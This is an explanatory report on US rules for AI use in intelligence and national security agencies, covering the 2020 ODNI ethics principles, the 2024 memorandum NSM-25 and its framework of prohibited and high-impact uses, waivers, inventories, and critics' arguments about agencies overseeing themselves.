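# US rules for AI in intelligence and national security agencies: the 2024 memorandum, its framework and its replacement

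## Why national security AI had separate rules, and the 2020 intelligence ethics principles

US intelligence and national security agencies use artificial intelligence for work ranging from office tasks to highly sensitive analysis. Much of that use is secret, so public lists of the systems each agency runs, a common check on government technology, cover little of it. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a companion framework to govern these systems. The rules barred some uses, required safeguards for others and required agencies to keep records. President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026 and ordered a new policy. Both presidents had to work out how officials can govern and report on AI when its uses are classified.

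### The systems that ordinary AI rules left out

The legal boundary is Congress's definition of "national security system" in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6). According to the text reproduced by NIST, the federal standards institute, the term covers government information systems that involve intelligence activities, cryptology for national security, command of military forces, or equipment built into a weapon. It also covers systems critical to directly fulfilling military or intelligence missions, and any system that an agency protects at all times under the procedures for classified information. Systems that contractors run for an agency are included.

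If the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has a tool that helps analysts sort messages, that tool is a national security system because it involves intelligence activities. An ordinary payroll system is not, because the U.S. Code excludes "routine administrative and business applications," giving payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management as examples. But this exclusion limits only the part of the definition that covers systems critical to missions, so a payroll system that an agency kept classified at all times would still seem to count.

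The White House's *Executive Order 13960*, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2020, set principles for trustworthy AI across the federal government. The principles covered only AI used "for purposes other than national security and defense", according to Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government*.

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets AI rules for ordinary federal systems, issued much more detailed requirements in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum known as M-24-10. The memorandum had exemptions for both systems and agencies. Section 2(c) excluded any AI that served as part of a national security system, whichever agency ran it. Under section 2(a), some requirements did not apply to the intelligence community,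 the 18 US intelligence organizations. Section 3(a)(iv) required each agency "except for the Department of Defense and the Intelligence Community" to list its AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version.

The two exemptions overlap but do not cover all the same uses. For example, an AI tool in the NSA's unclassified payroll system would fall outside the national security exemption but still stay off the public list because the NSA runs it. OMB asked agencies for yearly aggregate figures on uses they did not have to list individually, but only for uses otherwise within the memorandum's scope, which excluded national security systems.

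Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), had already given the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to oversee the drafting of a national security memorandum on AI and submit it to the president. The memorandum was to cover AI that formed part of a national security system or served "military and intelligence purposes", which is almost exactly what OMB left out five months later. The order also required the memorandum to direct risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of US persons and, "in appropriate contexts", of other people, and to address adversaries' use of AI against the United States and its allies. The deadline fell in late July 2024, and Biden issued the memorandum, NSM-25, on October 24.

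### The six principles of 2020

The intelligence agencies had not been without any guidance in the meantime. On July 23, 2020, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence community, published two documents that its director, John Ratcliffe, had recently approved. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020) credits data scientists and privacy and civil liberties officers with developing the longer of the two, a guide for staff. The shorter one, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, commits the agencies to six things:

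1. Respect the law and act with integrity. Agencies will respect human dignity, rights and freedoms, and comply fully with their legal authorities and with policies that protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
2. Be transparent and accountable. Agencies will provide "appropriate transparency" to the public and to their customers about AI methods, applications and uses, and will create ways to identify who is responsible for AI and its outcomes.
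3. Be objective and equitable. Agencies will take affirmative steps to identify and mitigate bias.
4. Keep development and use human-centered. Agencies will temper what the technology suggests with human judgment, especially when an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties.
5. Be secure and resilient. Agencies will use best practices for reliability, security and accuracy, and will minimize the influence that adversaries could have on their systems.
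6. Draw on science and technology. Agencies will work with one another and with outside researchers to make use of advances in research.

The transparency commitment is the most important one for outside oversight and the most heavily qualified. Agencies owe transparency only "within the bounds of security, technology, and releasability by law and policy", so an agency that classifies a use can keep it from the public and still comply with the principle. The principles leave disclosure decisions to the agencies, though officials expected to disclose some uses. Ben Huebner, then ODNI's civil liberties chief, told reporters that translation of open-source material might be releasable (Defense One, *New Intelligence-Community AI Principles Seek to Make Tools Useful — and Law-Abiding*, 2020).

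The principles also did not create new law. They "do not modify or supersede applicable laws, executive orders, or policies", and ODNI presented them as general norms for agencies to follow when applying existing rules.

### How the ethics guide works

The *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) consists mostly of questions in ten groups. Staff who buy, build, use or manage AI answer these questions as well as following their agency's procedures, and they document their reasoning.

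A team that wants software to transcribe foreign broadcasts, for example, would first ask "Is there a need to use AI to achieve this goal?" and whether another method would carry less risk. It would then work out which legal authorities, agreements or contracts govern the recordings and whether their limits carry over to later uses. It would also decide at what point a person has to check the output, and who that person will be. If the tool could contribute to an action that deprives someone of constitutional rights, the team would have to explain how it will keep an individual human involved and accountable.

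Before deployment, the team tests the system. It sets the accuracy it needs, looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and considers what it cannot learn if an outside vendor treats its methods as proprietary. It checks whether an auditor could later tell which version was running at a given moment, and on what data. It documents what the tool is for, what it is not for, and its known limits. For explainability, the team prepares to answer a policymaker who asks "How do you know this?" and decides how to mark output as coming from AI. It also sets an interval for periodic review, since accuracy can fall as the material the model processes changes. In the last group of questions, on stewardship, the team decides who maintains the system and who receives complaints that it no longer meets the guide. The team must ask whether that person has "authority to modify, limit, or stop the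 use of the AI".

The tenth subject is bias, some of which intelligence agencies introduce on purpose. They choose data and design models to screen out irrelevant material, concentrate on particular foreign targets and limit the collection of information about Americans. The guide therefore covers only "undesired bias", which it defines as bias that could undermine the validity and reliability of analysis, harm individuals or affect civil liberties. For example, a broadcast tool may be deliberately biased to ignore music and advertisements. If it also makes far more errors with one regional dialect than with others, that bias is undesired, because analysts may draw wrong conclusions about the people who speak it. Staff should reduce undesired bias as far as practicable without undermining the tool's usefulness, and one question is how much of it they are willing to accept.

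### A guide instead of rules

ODNI chose this form deliberately. The guide is "not a checklist", and Huebner repeated the point to reporters, describing the guide as a tool that gave the agencies a consistent approach. Dean Souleles, who ran ODNI's AI innovation hub, argued that it was "too early to define a long list of dos and don'ts" for a technology that officials were still learning to understand. C4ISRNET's *intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020) quotes them both. The argument has some merit, since the same questions have to work for an office scheduling tool and a system that picks out surveillance targets. Huebner also expected ODNI to revise the guide as agencies gained experience.

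The objection is that the two documents are not binding. Neither bans any use of AI, sets a deadline, or requires agencies to list their AI systems or report to the public. The guide makes a few firm statements, such as that every system must be tested for accuracy before deployment, but it sets no consequence for ignoring them, and a team could answer all ten groups of questions poorly and still go ahead.

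When reporters asked how ODNI would verify that agencies followed the guide, Huebner pointed to the teams' written records, which agency lawyers, inspectors general and privacy officers could read. This allows some oversight, but it is weak because it depends on the teams keeping records and on an overseer deciding to read them.

### What auditors found

Overseers reviewed agencies' AI work in 2024 because Congress had required it. The most detailed public account is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The FBI had set up an AI Ethics Council in November 2021 to check proposed uses against the 2020 principles and guide, among other standards. Once a project moves from research into planning, its team submits a form covering its purpose, benefits, risks, privacy and monitoring. The council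 meets the team and decides by majority vote. A team that cannot show compliance must revise its plan or retire the project.

The council approved 20 uses between January 2022 and July 2024, taking an average of 40 days for each. In July 2024, another 17 had been waiting an average of 173 days. The delay seems largely due to the FBI pausing all but urgent reviews that year as new federal rules came in. The auditors did not say how many uses the council rejected, so the figures don't show how strict it was.

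According to the audit, an FBI official said that AI on national security systems was originally exempt from the council's review. The FBI ended the exemption only in anticipation of NSM-25. The review is the best-documented use of the intelligence community's ethics guide, but in its first years it did not have to cover AI on the FBI's national security systems.

The other evidence is more limited. The Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office had a single AI tool, which another intelligence agency had built and vetted, and the DEA's draft guidelines cited the 2020 documents as criteria. At the Department of Energy's intelligence office, auditors found no AI policy and no work under way on one. Officials there did not know whether ODNI had issued standards for acquiring and using AI. They said they would consult industry ethics frameworks, NIST guidance and their own department's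 guide to generative AI, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024). They did not name the 2020 ethics guide among these sources, four years after its release. The three offices are a small sample of the intelligence community and do not include the CIA or the NSA.

### From guidance to directive

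Congress gave the 2020 documents some legal weight in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, the director must set AI policies for the intelligence community and keep them consistent with the principles and guide "or any successor guidance". This requirement applies to the director's policies, not to each use of AI. A year later Congress set a December 2024 deadline for policies on monitoring, auditing and documenting models. Progress was slow, and the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General counted ten provisions of the 2022 law that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration could not complete until the Office of the Director of National Intelligence acted.

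Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines signed the resulting directive on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made the ethics guidance mandatory. It requires agencies to develop safeguards for civil liberties and privacy, which "shall include adherence to IC guidance on AI ethics", and it lists the 2020 principles and guide, or their successors, as examples.

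The directive also supplied much of the machinery that the guide lacked:

- Each agency names a chief AI officer, and a chief AI officer for the whole community chairs a council of them.
- Agencies audit their AI periodically and enter each model in a central registry.
- Staff must have a way to report misuse, anonymously when appropriate.
- People who receive intelligence data that AI produced or substantially influenced must be told so, unless secrecy or operations prevent it.
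- Each agency keeps an inventory of its restricted AI uses and of its waivers, which are exemptions from required safeguards. It reports a waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days, and hands over the inventory when that officer asks for it.

These measures improve internal oversight, but the directive doesn't require a public inventory or report, and the audits need only be reviewable by the agency's own personnel. Free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified, on the same terms as everyone else, are exempt from most of the directive, but not from its risk-management rules.

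ODNI told the community's chief AI officer to adopt the restrictions and minimum practices of NSM-25 and the framework, and to add to them if needed, instead of writing its own list of forbidden uses. ODNI later amended the directive to reflect President Trump's orders of January 20, 2025, against diversity programs. Compared with the original text, the amended directive drops the diversity office's role but keeps the references to NSM-25 and the 2020 ethics documents. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that in March 2026 ODNI was developing a further framework and standards to speed up AI adoption across the agencies.

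## What the October 2024 memorandum and framework banned and restricted

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, set three objectives: the United States should lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; its agencies should use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards; and the country should keep working toward stable international governance of the technology. Much of the text concerned matters beyond the government's own use of AI, such as visas for AI researchers, power for data centers and tests of commercial models. The limits on what agencies could do with AI came from section 4.2.

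Section 4.2 made agency heads responsible for monitoring, assessing and mitigating the risks of their own AI. It listed nine kinds of risk, including physical harm, discrimination and "data spillage", in which a model trained on classified material reveals some of it on a network where that material is not permitted. The section left the detailed rules to a separate framework, which had to name prohibited uses, define high-impact uses and set minimum practices for the high-impact ones. The framework was to be the national security counterpart of OMB's M-24-10 and as consistent with it as possible.

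One reason for having two documents, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* by the Washington think tank CSIS, was that the framework was easier to amend, since a National Security Council committee could revise it without a new presidential memorandum. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, so the public text may not contain every rule. Officials said the annex mainly addressed threats from adversaries, but Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024) noted that the published documents do not identify the other "sensitive" issues in it.

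### Which AI the rules covered

NSM-25 applied to every intelligence agency, and to any other agency when it used AI as part of a national security system, but not to the Executive Office of the President. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* governed only AI that formed part of a national security system. M-24-10 governed all other federal AI, such as a tool in the NSA's unclassified payroll system.

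The framework governed only the parts of a system that relied on AI. If a counterterrorism database had an AI feature that matched names across alphabets, the rules applied to the name matching but not to the database's storage or login page. The rules covered new and existing AI, including AI that contractors developed for the government. They also covered every type of AI, as CSIS pointed out, whereas NSM-25 concentrated on the most capable general-purpose models.

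The framework did not apply to six activities. Agencies could do basic or applied research without following it, unless they were trying to develop a particular application for their own use. They could evaluate a vendor's product solely to decide whether to buy it, provided they were not already using it in operations. They could also run AI under controlled conditions to complete the tests the framework required. Nor did the framework apply when they regulated AI outside government agencies, examined a product whose provider was a possible target of enforcement or national security action, or developed general standards for measuring AI.

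### The nine prohibited uses

The framework barred agencies from using AI in any way that violated domestic or international law, or "with the intent or purpose" of doing nine specific things. Agencies could get waivers from the safeguards on high-impact uses but not from these bans (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*).

Two of the nine bans had no exceptions. One barred agencies from removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. AI could still help analyze a missile warning, for example, as long as a person remained part of the process. Breaking Defense described this ban as a reaffirmation of longstanding US policy. Liang reported that Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping renewed their commitment to the same principle about three weeks later.

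The other barred AI from making the final decision on a person's immigration classification, including a refugee or asylum claim, or on their admission to the United States. Because it covered only final decisions, an AI tool could recommend that an officer refuse entry, and the officer could accept the recommendation.

The other seven bans depended on a qualifier or a condition:

| Prohibited purpose | Qualifier or condition | What the wording left open |
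|---|---|---|
| Profiling, targeting or tracking people for exercising protected rights, such as speech or assembly | "based solely on" that exercise | Tracking a protester when the agency can cite another reason, such as a suspicious contact |
| Suppressing or burdening free speech or access to a lawyer | "unlawfully" | Any burden that existing law permits |
| Disadvantaging people over religion, race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, sex, gender, gender identity or sexual orientation | "unlawfully" | Any difference in treatment that existing law permits |
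| Detecting or inferring a person's emotional state from data about that person | except for a "lawful and justified reason" | Supporting the health of consenting government staff, and any other reason that an agency can justify |
| Inferring religion, race, ethnicity, disability, sexual orientation, gender identity or political identity from biometric data | "relying solely on" such data | The same inference from a face image combined with a name or travel history |
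| Estimating civilian casualties and collateral damage before a strike | without rigorous testing and without oversight by trained, responsible staff | AI estimates that meet both conditions |
| Producing and circulating reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI output | without sufficient warning to the reader | AI-only reports with a clear label, and unlabeled reports that also draw on human work |

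The bans on unlawfully suppressing speech and unlawfully disadvantaging people were redundant because the framework already prohibited agencies from breaking the law with AI.

The word "solely" leaves a larger gap, because agencies rarely act on a single fact. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published expert reactions in October 2024. In them, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that agencies can typically point to some factor besides speech as their reason for targeting someone. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) added that intelligence programs at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long got around similar restrictions by citing another basis, "however vague or unfounded".

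The opening phrase, "with the intent or purpose", narrowed the whole list. If a tool disadvantaged an ethnic group only because of poor training data, the agency would not have breached the ban, since nobody intended the result. The safeguards for high-impact uses were supposed to catch that kind of harm.

The entries on casualty estimates and AI-only reports set conditions for use rather than outright bans. But because they were on the prohibited list, agencies could not waive them. An agency could obtain a waiver from testing a high-impact tool, but not from testing a tool that estimated civilian casualties.

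### High-impact uses and decisions about federal staff

A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks. The risks could be to national security, international norms, democratic values, human or civil rights, civil liberties, privacy or safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition. They also had to presume that a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of any of seven activities:

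1. Tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action.
2. Classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, insider threat or other national security threat, to inform decisions that could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status, entry to the country or constitutional rights.
3. Determining a person's immigration classification or admission to the country.
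4. Activities on M-24-10's own list of sensitive uses, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or had a bearing on immigration. Patel gave facial recognition and social media monitoring as examples.
5. Designing, developing, testing, managing or decommissioning sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials or systems that could unintentionally become usable as weapons.
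6. Deploying malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, where this risks unintended behavior, autonomous spread, or damage to critical infrastructure.
7. Using AI as the only means of producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis.

The list was not exhaustive, and department heads had to add categories to it or to the list of prohibited uses as their missions required. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 continued to govern autonomous weapons.

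The presumption was easier to meet than the general definition because AI can significantly influence an outcome without being a principal basis for it. The White House text did not explain how an agency could rebut the presumption.

Some activities appeared on both the prohibited and high-impact lists, with different rules depending on how much the agency relied on AI. An agency could not let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim, but could use AI to help determine the claim if the agency followed the minimum practices. The framework also prohibited intelligence analysis based solely on AI unless it carried a warning to readers. An agency could circulate a finished analysis with that warning, but only after treating the use as high-impact.

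Uses that affected federal personnel formed a separate category with a lower threshold. A use fell into this category if the AI's output was a "significant basis" for a decision with a legal, material or similar effect on a service member, a civilian employee or someone with a job offer. Agencies had to presume that the category covered AI that significantly influenced hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, dismissal, or assessments of staff performance or health.

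The minimum practices also applied to staff, who received four further protections. Agencies had to consult the workforce, notify staff and obtain their consent, tell them when AI had informed an adverse decision such as a loss of access to classified information, and have a person consider the case if they disputed the result. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "where practicable" weakened most of these duties. The framework had no comparable duty to notify the public, and neither it nor NSM-25 created rights that anyone could enforce in court.

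### What agencies had to do before and during use

Agencies had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to begin following the minimum practices for high-impact AI, whether new or already in use.

The agency first had to assess the tool's purpose, benefits and risks. It had to support the expected benefit with metrics or qualitative analysis and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It also had to document how the system might fail and what extra measures would reduce the risks. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks", the agency should not use the AI. This was the closest provision to a general limit on high-impact uses, but the framework did not define "meaningfully" and left the judgment to the agency that wanted the tool.

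As part of the assessment, the agency had to document, as far as practicable, where the data behind the system came from, whether they were relevant and reliable, whether they covered the range of inputs the system would receive, and how the agency would measure and limit errors. If it could not see a company's training data, it had to get an adequate description from the company.

The agency then tested the system in a realistic context. If the tests did not confirm that the AI worked as intended, delivered its benefits and kept risks sufficiently low, the agency should not use it. The framework encouraged small pilots before a wider release.

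A reviewer who had not been directly involved in developing the system also had to evaluate it for its planned use, but only "to the extent practicable". The reviewer could work for the same agency, and the framework suggested the chief AI officer as one option. That officer, or a designee, also chaired the governance board that received the evaluation. The officer's duties also included removing barriers to AI use.

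Several practices concerned the people who used the AI or were subject to it:

- The agency looked for causes of unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, including large differences in accuracy between demographic groups.
- It took steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny.
- It trained operators on the particular tool, including its limits and the ways it was likely to fail.
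- It made identifiable people accountable for decisions that used AI, and gave staff a protected way to report unsafe or prohibited uses.

After deploying a system, the agency had to keep monitoring and testing it and share the results with its operators. People had to review the system periodically to check whether the context, risks or benefits had changed, and the agency had to deal with new risks as they emerged. The agency also needed a process for sending the riskiest uses to senior leaders for approval, including any that could damage the country's reputation or foreign policy interests.

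### Example: scoring travelers as suspected terrorists

Suppose a border agency wants a tool that scores every arriving traveler for likely links to terrorism. The tool draws on travel records, intelligence reports and social media posts, and runs on a national security system.

The framework ruled out some versions of such a tool, but not all. The agency could not let the tool make the final determination to refuse someone entry. It could not target people solely for their political posts, or use face images alone to infer their ethnicity. It could probably consider the posts alongside flight history, unless another law forbade it. If the agency also used the tool to look for nervousness in airport video, it would need a "lawful and justified reason". The framework's only example of such a reason was the health of consenting staff, but an agency might argue that counterterrorism qualified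 too.

The tool would almost certainly be high-impact, because both classifying people as suspected terrorists and deciding whom to admit were on the list. The agency would have to complete the assessment, which could show that most of the people flagged are innocent. If one million travelers included ten terrorists, a tool that flagged nine of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in 1,000 flagged travelers would be a terrorist.

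The agency would have to weigh the nine detections against those 10,000 errors and compare the tool with alternatives such as existing watchlists. It would need to test the tool on a realistic flow of travelers, since a test sample in which half the people were known suspects would hide the problem. If the error rate were 4% for travelers from one region, the agency would also have to look for the cause and mitigate it. But the framework set no maximum error rate, so the agency would have to decide whether 10,000 wrong flags were acceptable.

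If a high score only sent the traveler to an officer, who made the decision, the ban on final determinations by AI would no longer be a problem. The agency could also argue that the score was not a principal basis for the outcome, because the officer interviewed the traveler and reached an independent judgment. But the presumption makes this argument difficult, because the score would still determine who was questioned and so would significantly influence who was classified as a threat.

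The tool would therefore probably remain high-impact, and the agency would still have to follow all the minimum practices. The agency's main concern would shift to automation bias, and it would want to check how often officers disagreed with high scores. The argument that the tool was not high-impact would be stronger if officers reviewed every traveler thoroughly and the score only set the order of review. Officials inside the agency would decide. The framework suggested procedures for handling complaints, but a traveler who never learned of the score would have little reason to file one.

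### How strong were the bans?

In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of* (2024), held the day before the release, a senior official described the bans as "not surprising". The official argued that they would speed up AI adoption, because agencies experiment less when they don't know what law and policy allow. The official said the government had already seen this happen, but gave no example.

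Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the same case in a speech the next day, arguing that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that early railroad safety standards had allowed trains to run faster (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). CSIS argued more concretely that government staff may avoid AI because they fear breaking a rule they have never heard of, and that a list of forbidden uses, with a procedure for approving risky ones, reduces that fear. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a Pentagon post working on AI, told Breaking Defense that NSM-25 balanced clear limits with rapid adoption.

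Patel called most of the bans "very narrowly scoped", and Toomey argued that their qualifiers weakened them. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of an expert review, reported a similar concern about some of the bans. Patel and Toomey both contributed to that review, so it does not independently confirm their criticism.

Other experts who wrote for Just Security were less critical or had different concerns. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House official, was encouraged to see any list of prohibited uses, especially one that included emotion detection, but could not yet tell whether the exceptions covered rare cases or left large gaps. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, wanted officials to keep reviewing the categories in case they restricted useful national security work too much. The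 law firm Covington pointed out that OMB's 2024 memoranda, which set the civilian rules, contained no categorical prohibitions, so the framework's bans went further in that respect.

Officials and critics were partly arguing about different things. A ban that restates the law can reassure staff without giving anyone else more protection. The officials' argument works best for plain rules, such as the ones on nuclear weapons and final immigration decisions. It works poorly for rules that depend on wording such as "solely" or "lawful and justified reason", because staff would still have to ask a lawyer what they could do. The critics seem right that most of the bans were weak as restrictions.

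The high-impact rules probably mattered more, because they covered many uses that the bans did not. Their weakness was that each agency applied them to itself. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, proposed in Just Security that the National Security Council lead an interagency review of high-impact operations generally, which the framework did not require. *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, found that oversight appeared to stay mostly within the agency using the AI.

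## What agencies had to record and report, and what was published

Anyone who wanted to check how an agency applied the rules to itself had to rely on the agency's records. NSM-25 and the framework required many records, but most went to the national security adviser, a White House aide to the president, and only a small part was due to be made public.

### Who received which records

The main record was an annual inventory. The White House framework required each covered agency to list its high-impact AI uses, including any that operated under waivers, and to describe each use's purpose, expected benefits and risks, and how the agency was managing those risks. The inventory went to the head of the agency and the national security adviser, and agencies did not have to publish any version of it.

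Civilian AI was subject to a different rule. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), for example, publishes a list of its "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, and *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) gives an overview. In the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, Congress exempted the intelligence community and the Pentagon from publishing such lists. But the Brennan Center pointed out that the act did not mention national security systems. The exemption for national security systems at DHS and the State Department, outside their intelligence offices, therefore seems to have come from the White House rather than Congress.

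The other duties allowed varying degrees of publicity:

| Record | Contents | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, yearly | High-impact uses, with their purposes, benefits and risks | Agency head and national security adviser | No public version required |
| Waiver notice, within three days | Scope, justification and evidence | Department head and national security adviser | No public version required |
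| Waiver total, yearly | Number of waivers and how many were active | The public | Yes |
| Waiver details, yearly | Scope, justification and evidence for every waiver | Readers of existing civil liberties reports, including Congress | Only as far as protecting sources and methods allowed |
| Category lists | Prohibited and high-impact categories that a department had added | The public and the national security adviser | Yes, apart from classified annexes |
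| Oversight report, at least yearly | Work of the officials overseeing AI, such as reviews of risk management | Agency head, at a minimum | As far as secrecy rules and other laws allowed |
| Departmental guidance, reviewed yearly | Rules for AI on national security systems | The department's own agencies, after the national security adviser had received it | "To the extent feasible and appropriate" |
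| Progress report, yearly for at least five years | Work on every task in NSM-25 and its classified annex, and future plans | The president, through the national security adviser | No public version required |

The waiver total was the only item that departments had to publish in full, and it consisted of two numbers.

The framework's inventory also covered only high-impact AI uses, while OMB's civilian rules covered AI uses generally. Secrecy did not explain this gap. Suppose the border agency in the earlier example decided that its traveler scores only set the order of review and so were not high-impact. The minimum practices would not apply to the tool, and it would not appear on the list that the White House received. The adviser could not easily question the agency's decision without knowing about it.

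Under the White House memorandum, the progress reports came from the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy, as well as ODNI, the US mission to the United Nations and the US Agency for International Development. The CIA, the NSA and two other intelligence agencies wrote their own accounts, which ODNI had to attach in full. DHS and the Department of Justice were not on the list, although much of their immigration and law enforcement work was the kind the framework presumed to be high-impact.

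### How waivers worked

A waiver exempted one AI application, or one component of it, from one or more of the minimum practices, but it could not permit a prohibited use. Only the agency's chief AI officer could grant a waiver, after consulting the civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials", so the chief AI officer could apparently consult other officials instead.

The officer had to assess the risks of the particular system in its context and put the decision in writing. The possible grounds were that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The ground about agency operations was probably the easiest to meet, because the framework did not define "unacceptable" or "critical".

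Suppose an agency is searching for hostages and has a new tool that identifies speakers from intercepted calls. Testing it under realistic conditions would take three weeks. The chief AI officer could waive the testing requirement because the delay would impede a critical operation. The other minimum practices would still apply, so the agency would have to train the operators and make someone accountable for decisions based on the tool.

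The officer would tell the agency's leaders about the waiver immediately. Within three days, the department head and the national security adviser would receive its scope, the reasons for it and the supporting evidence. ODNI could combine the notices from the intelligence organizations into one report. The public would eventually see the waiver only as part of a yearly total, without learning which agency had issued it or which safeguard it had skipped.

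Waivers lasted up to one year. The officer had to keep a central record of them, review each one annually, reassess it if the system or its context changed significantly, and report any decision to revoke it. The framework set no limit on how many times the officer could renew a waiver, so an emergency exemption could become permanent. The adviser received the notices but had no veto under the framework.

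### Oversight inside the agencies

Agencies had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and set up a governance board, or assign the board's work to an existing body. The board included senior officials for technology, cybersecurity, data, privacy, purchasing, budgets, law and the agency's main mission. The chief AI officer ran the inventory, oversaw compliance and granted waivers, but was also supposed to promote AI. An officer who wanted a project to succeed could therefore also decide whether it could skip a safeguard.

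Separate oversight officials provided a partial check. Agencies had to have officials responsible for privacy, civil liberties, transparency and safety, who reported directly to the head of the agency or the principal deputy. The framework listed tasks that "should be considered" for them: reviewing incidents of misuse, reporting them to senior leaders, handling complaints, including anonymous ones, and seeking the views of outside groups and affected communities. Agencies did not have to assign them all of these tasks.

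Agencies also had to update their whistleblower procedures as appropriate, so that staff could report to oversight officials any AI that improperly harmed civil liberties, privacy or safety.

The ODNI directive of January 2025 added a second level of review for the intelligence community. The community's chief AI officer had to share every waiver with ODNI's civil liberties officer, who had to report on AI oversight to the director at least once a year. An official outside the CIA and the NSA could therefore see their waivers, though that official was still part of the intelligence community.

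Some of these requirements did not depend on NSM-25. A December 2025 law, now in the U.S. Code, requires the head of each intelligence organization to track how its AI performs, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness. It also requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk.

### The dispute over self-oversight

Civil liberties groups had asked for more in a July 2024 letter, before the White House finished its work (Brennan Center, 2024). They called for rules that would let Congress and the public understand how agencies used AI for national security, and they wanted those rules to start from OMB's civilian memorandum.

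After the release, Toomey of the ACLU told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that the agencies "must not be left to police themselves". Patel wrote the most detailed criticism, in Just Security, arguing that outsiders could not judge whether the safeguards worked because they could not tell which programs came under the framework and which under OMB's rules. Patel also doubted that the yearly civil liberties reports would reveal much, because past ones had often been "sanitized".

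As evidence, Patel cited the record of DHS, which already had a privacy office and a civil rights office. According to Patel, those offices had weak powers and little support from leaders, and had consistently failed to stop religious profiling, surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs, and intelligence reports on journalists. If that account is right, the framework's requirement that every agency have oversight officials would achieve little unless those officials also had more authority.

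Two former National Security Council officials raised similar concerns. Brianna Rosen wrote that letting an intelligence agency oversee its own waivers amounted to "grading its own homework", and noted that no external oversight board was required. Rosen welcomed the whistleblower provisions but did not think they could replace such a board. Ashley Deeks argued that agencies working in secret should have to justify their decisions to people at some distance from the work. Deeks thought the new boards and the group of chief AI officers might be enough for this, but wanted Congress and close allies to ask how agencies were carrying out NSM-25. Deeks also wanted a strict standard for waivers.

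Deeks pointed out that NSM-25 required no reports to Congress. The framework partly filled this gap by adding waiver details to the reports that civil liberties officers already sent to Congress under a 2007 law. It did not add the inventory to those reports, so lawmakers might learn about a system that received a waiver without seeing the agency's other high-impact uses.

The government's case for secrecy is in NSM-25. The White House listed the public's lack of information about national security AI as a risk, but attributed it to "the necessity to protect classified or controlled information". The memorandum called for as much transparency as was "practicable and appropriate". It did not explain how disclosure would cause harm, but the likely argument is that it would help people evade surveillance. For example, an entry for a tool that transcribes a rare dialect from intercepted calls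 would warn its speakers that the NSA can intercept and understand their calls, and a description of the tool's known weaknesses would help them avoid it.

This is a good argument against publishing a detailed NSA inventory, but a much weaker one against letting outsiders with security clearances review it. In *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published in Just Security before NSM-25 came out, Patel and Toomey proposed using the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model. Patel later noted that the board, which is independent of the agencies, was already examining national security AI and could do the job itself. Such a body could read the classified inventory without publishing it.

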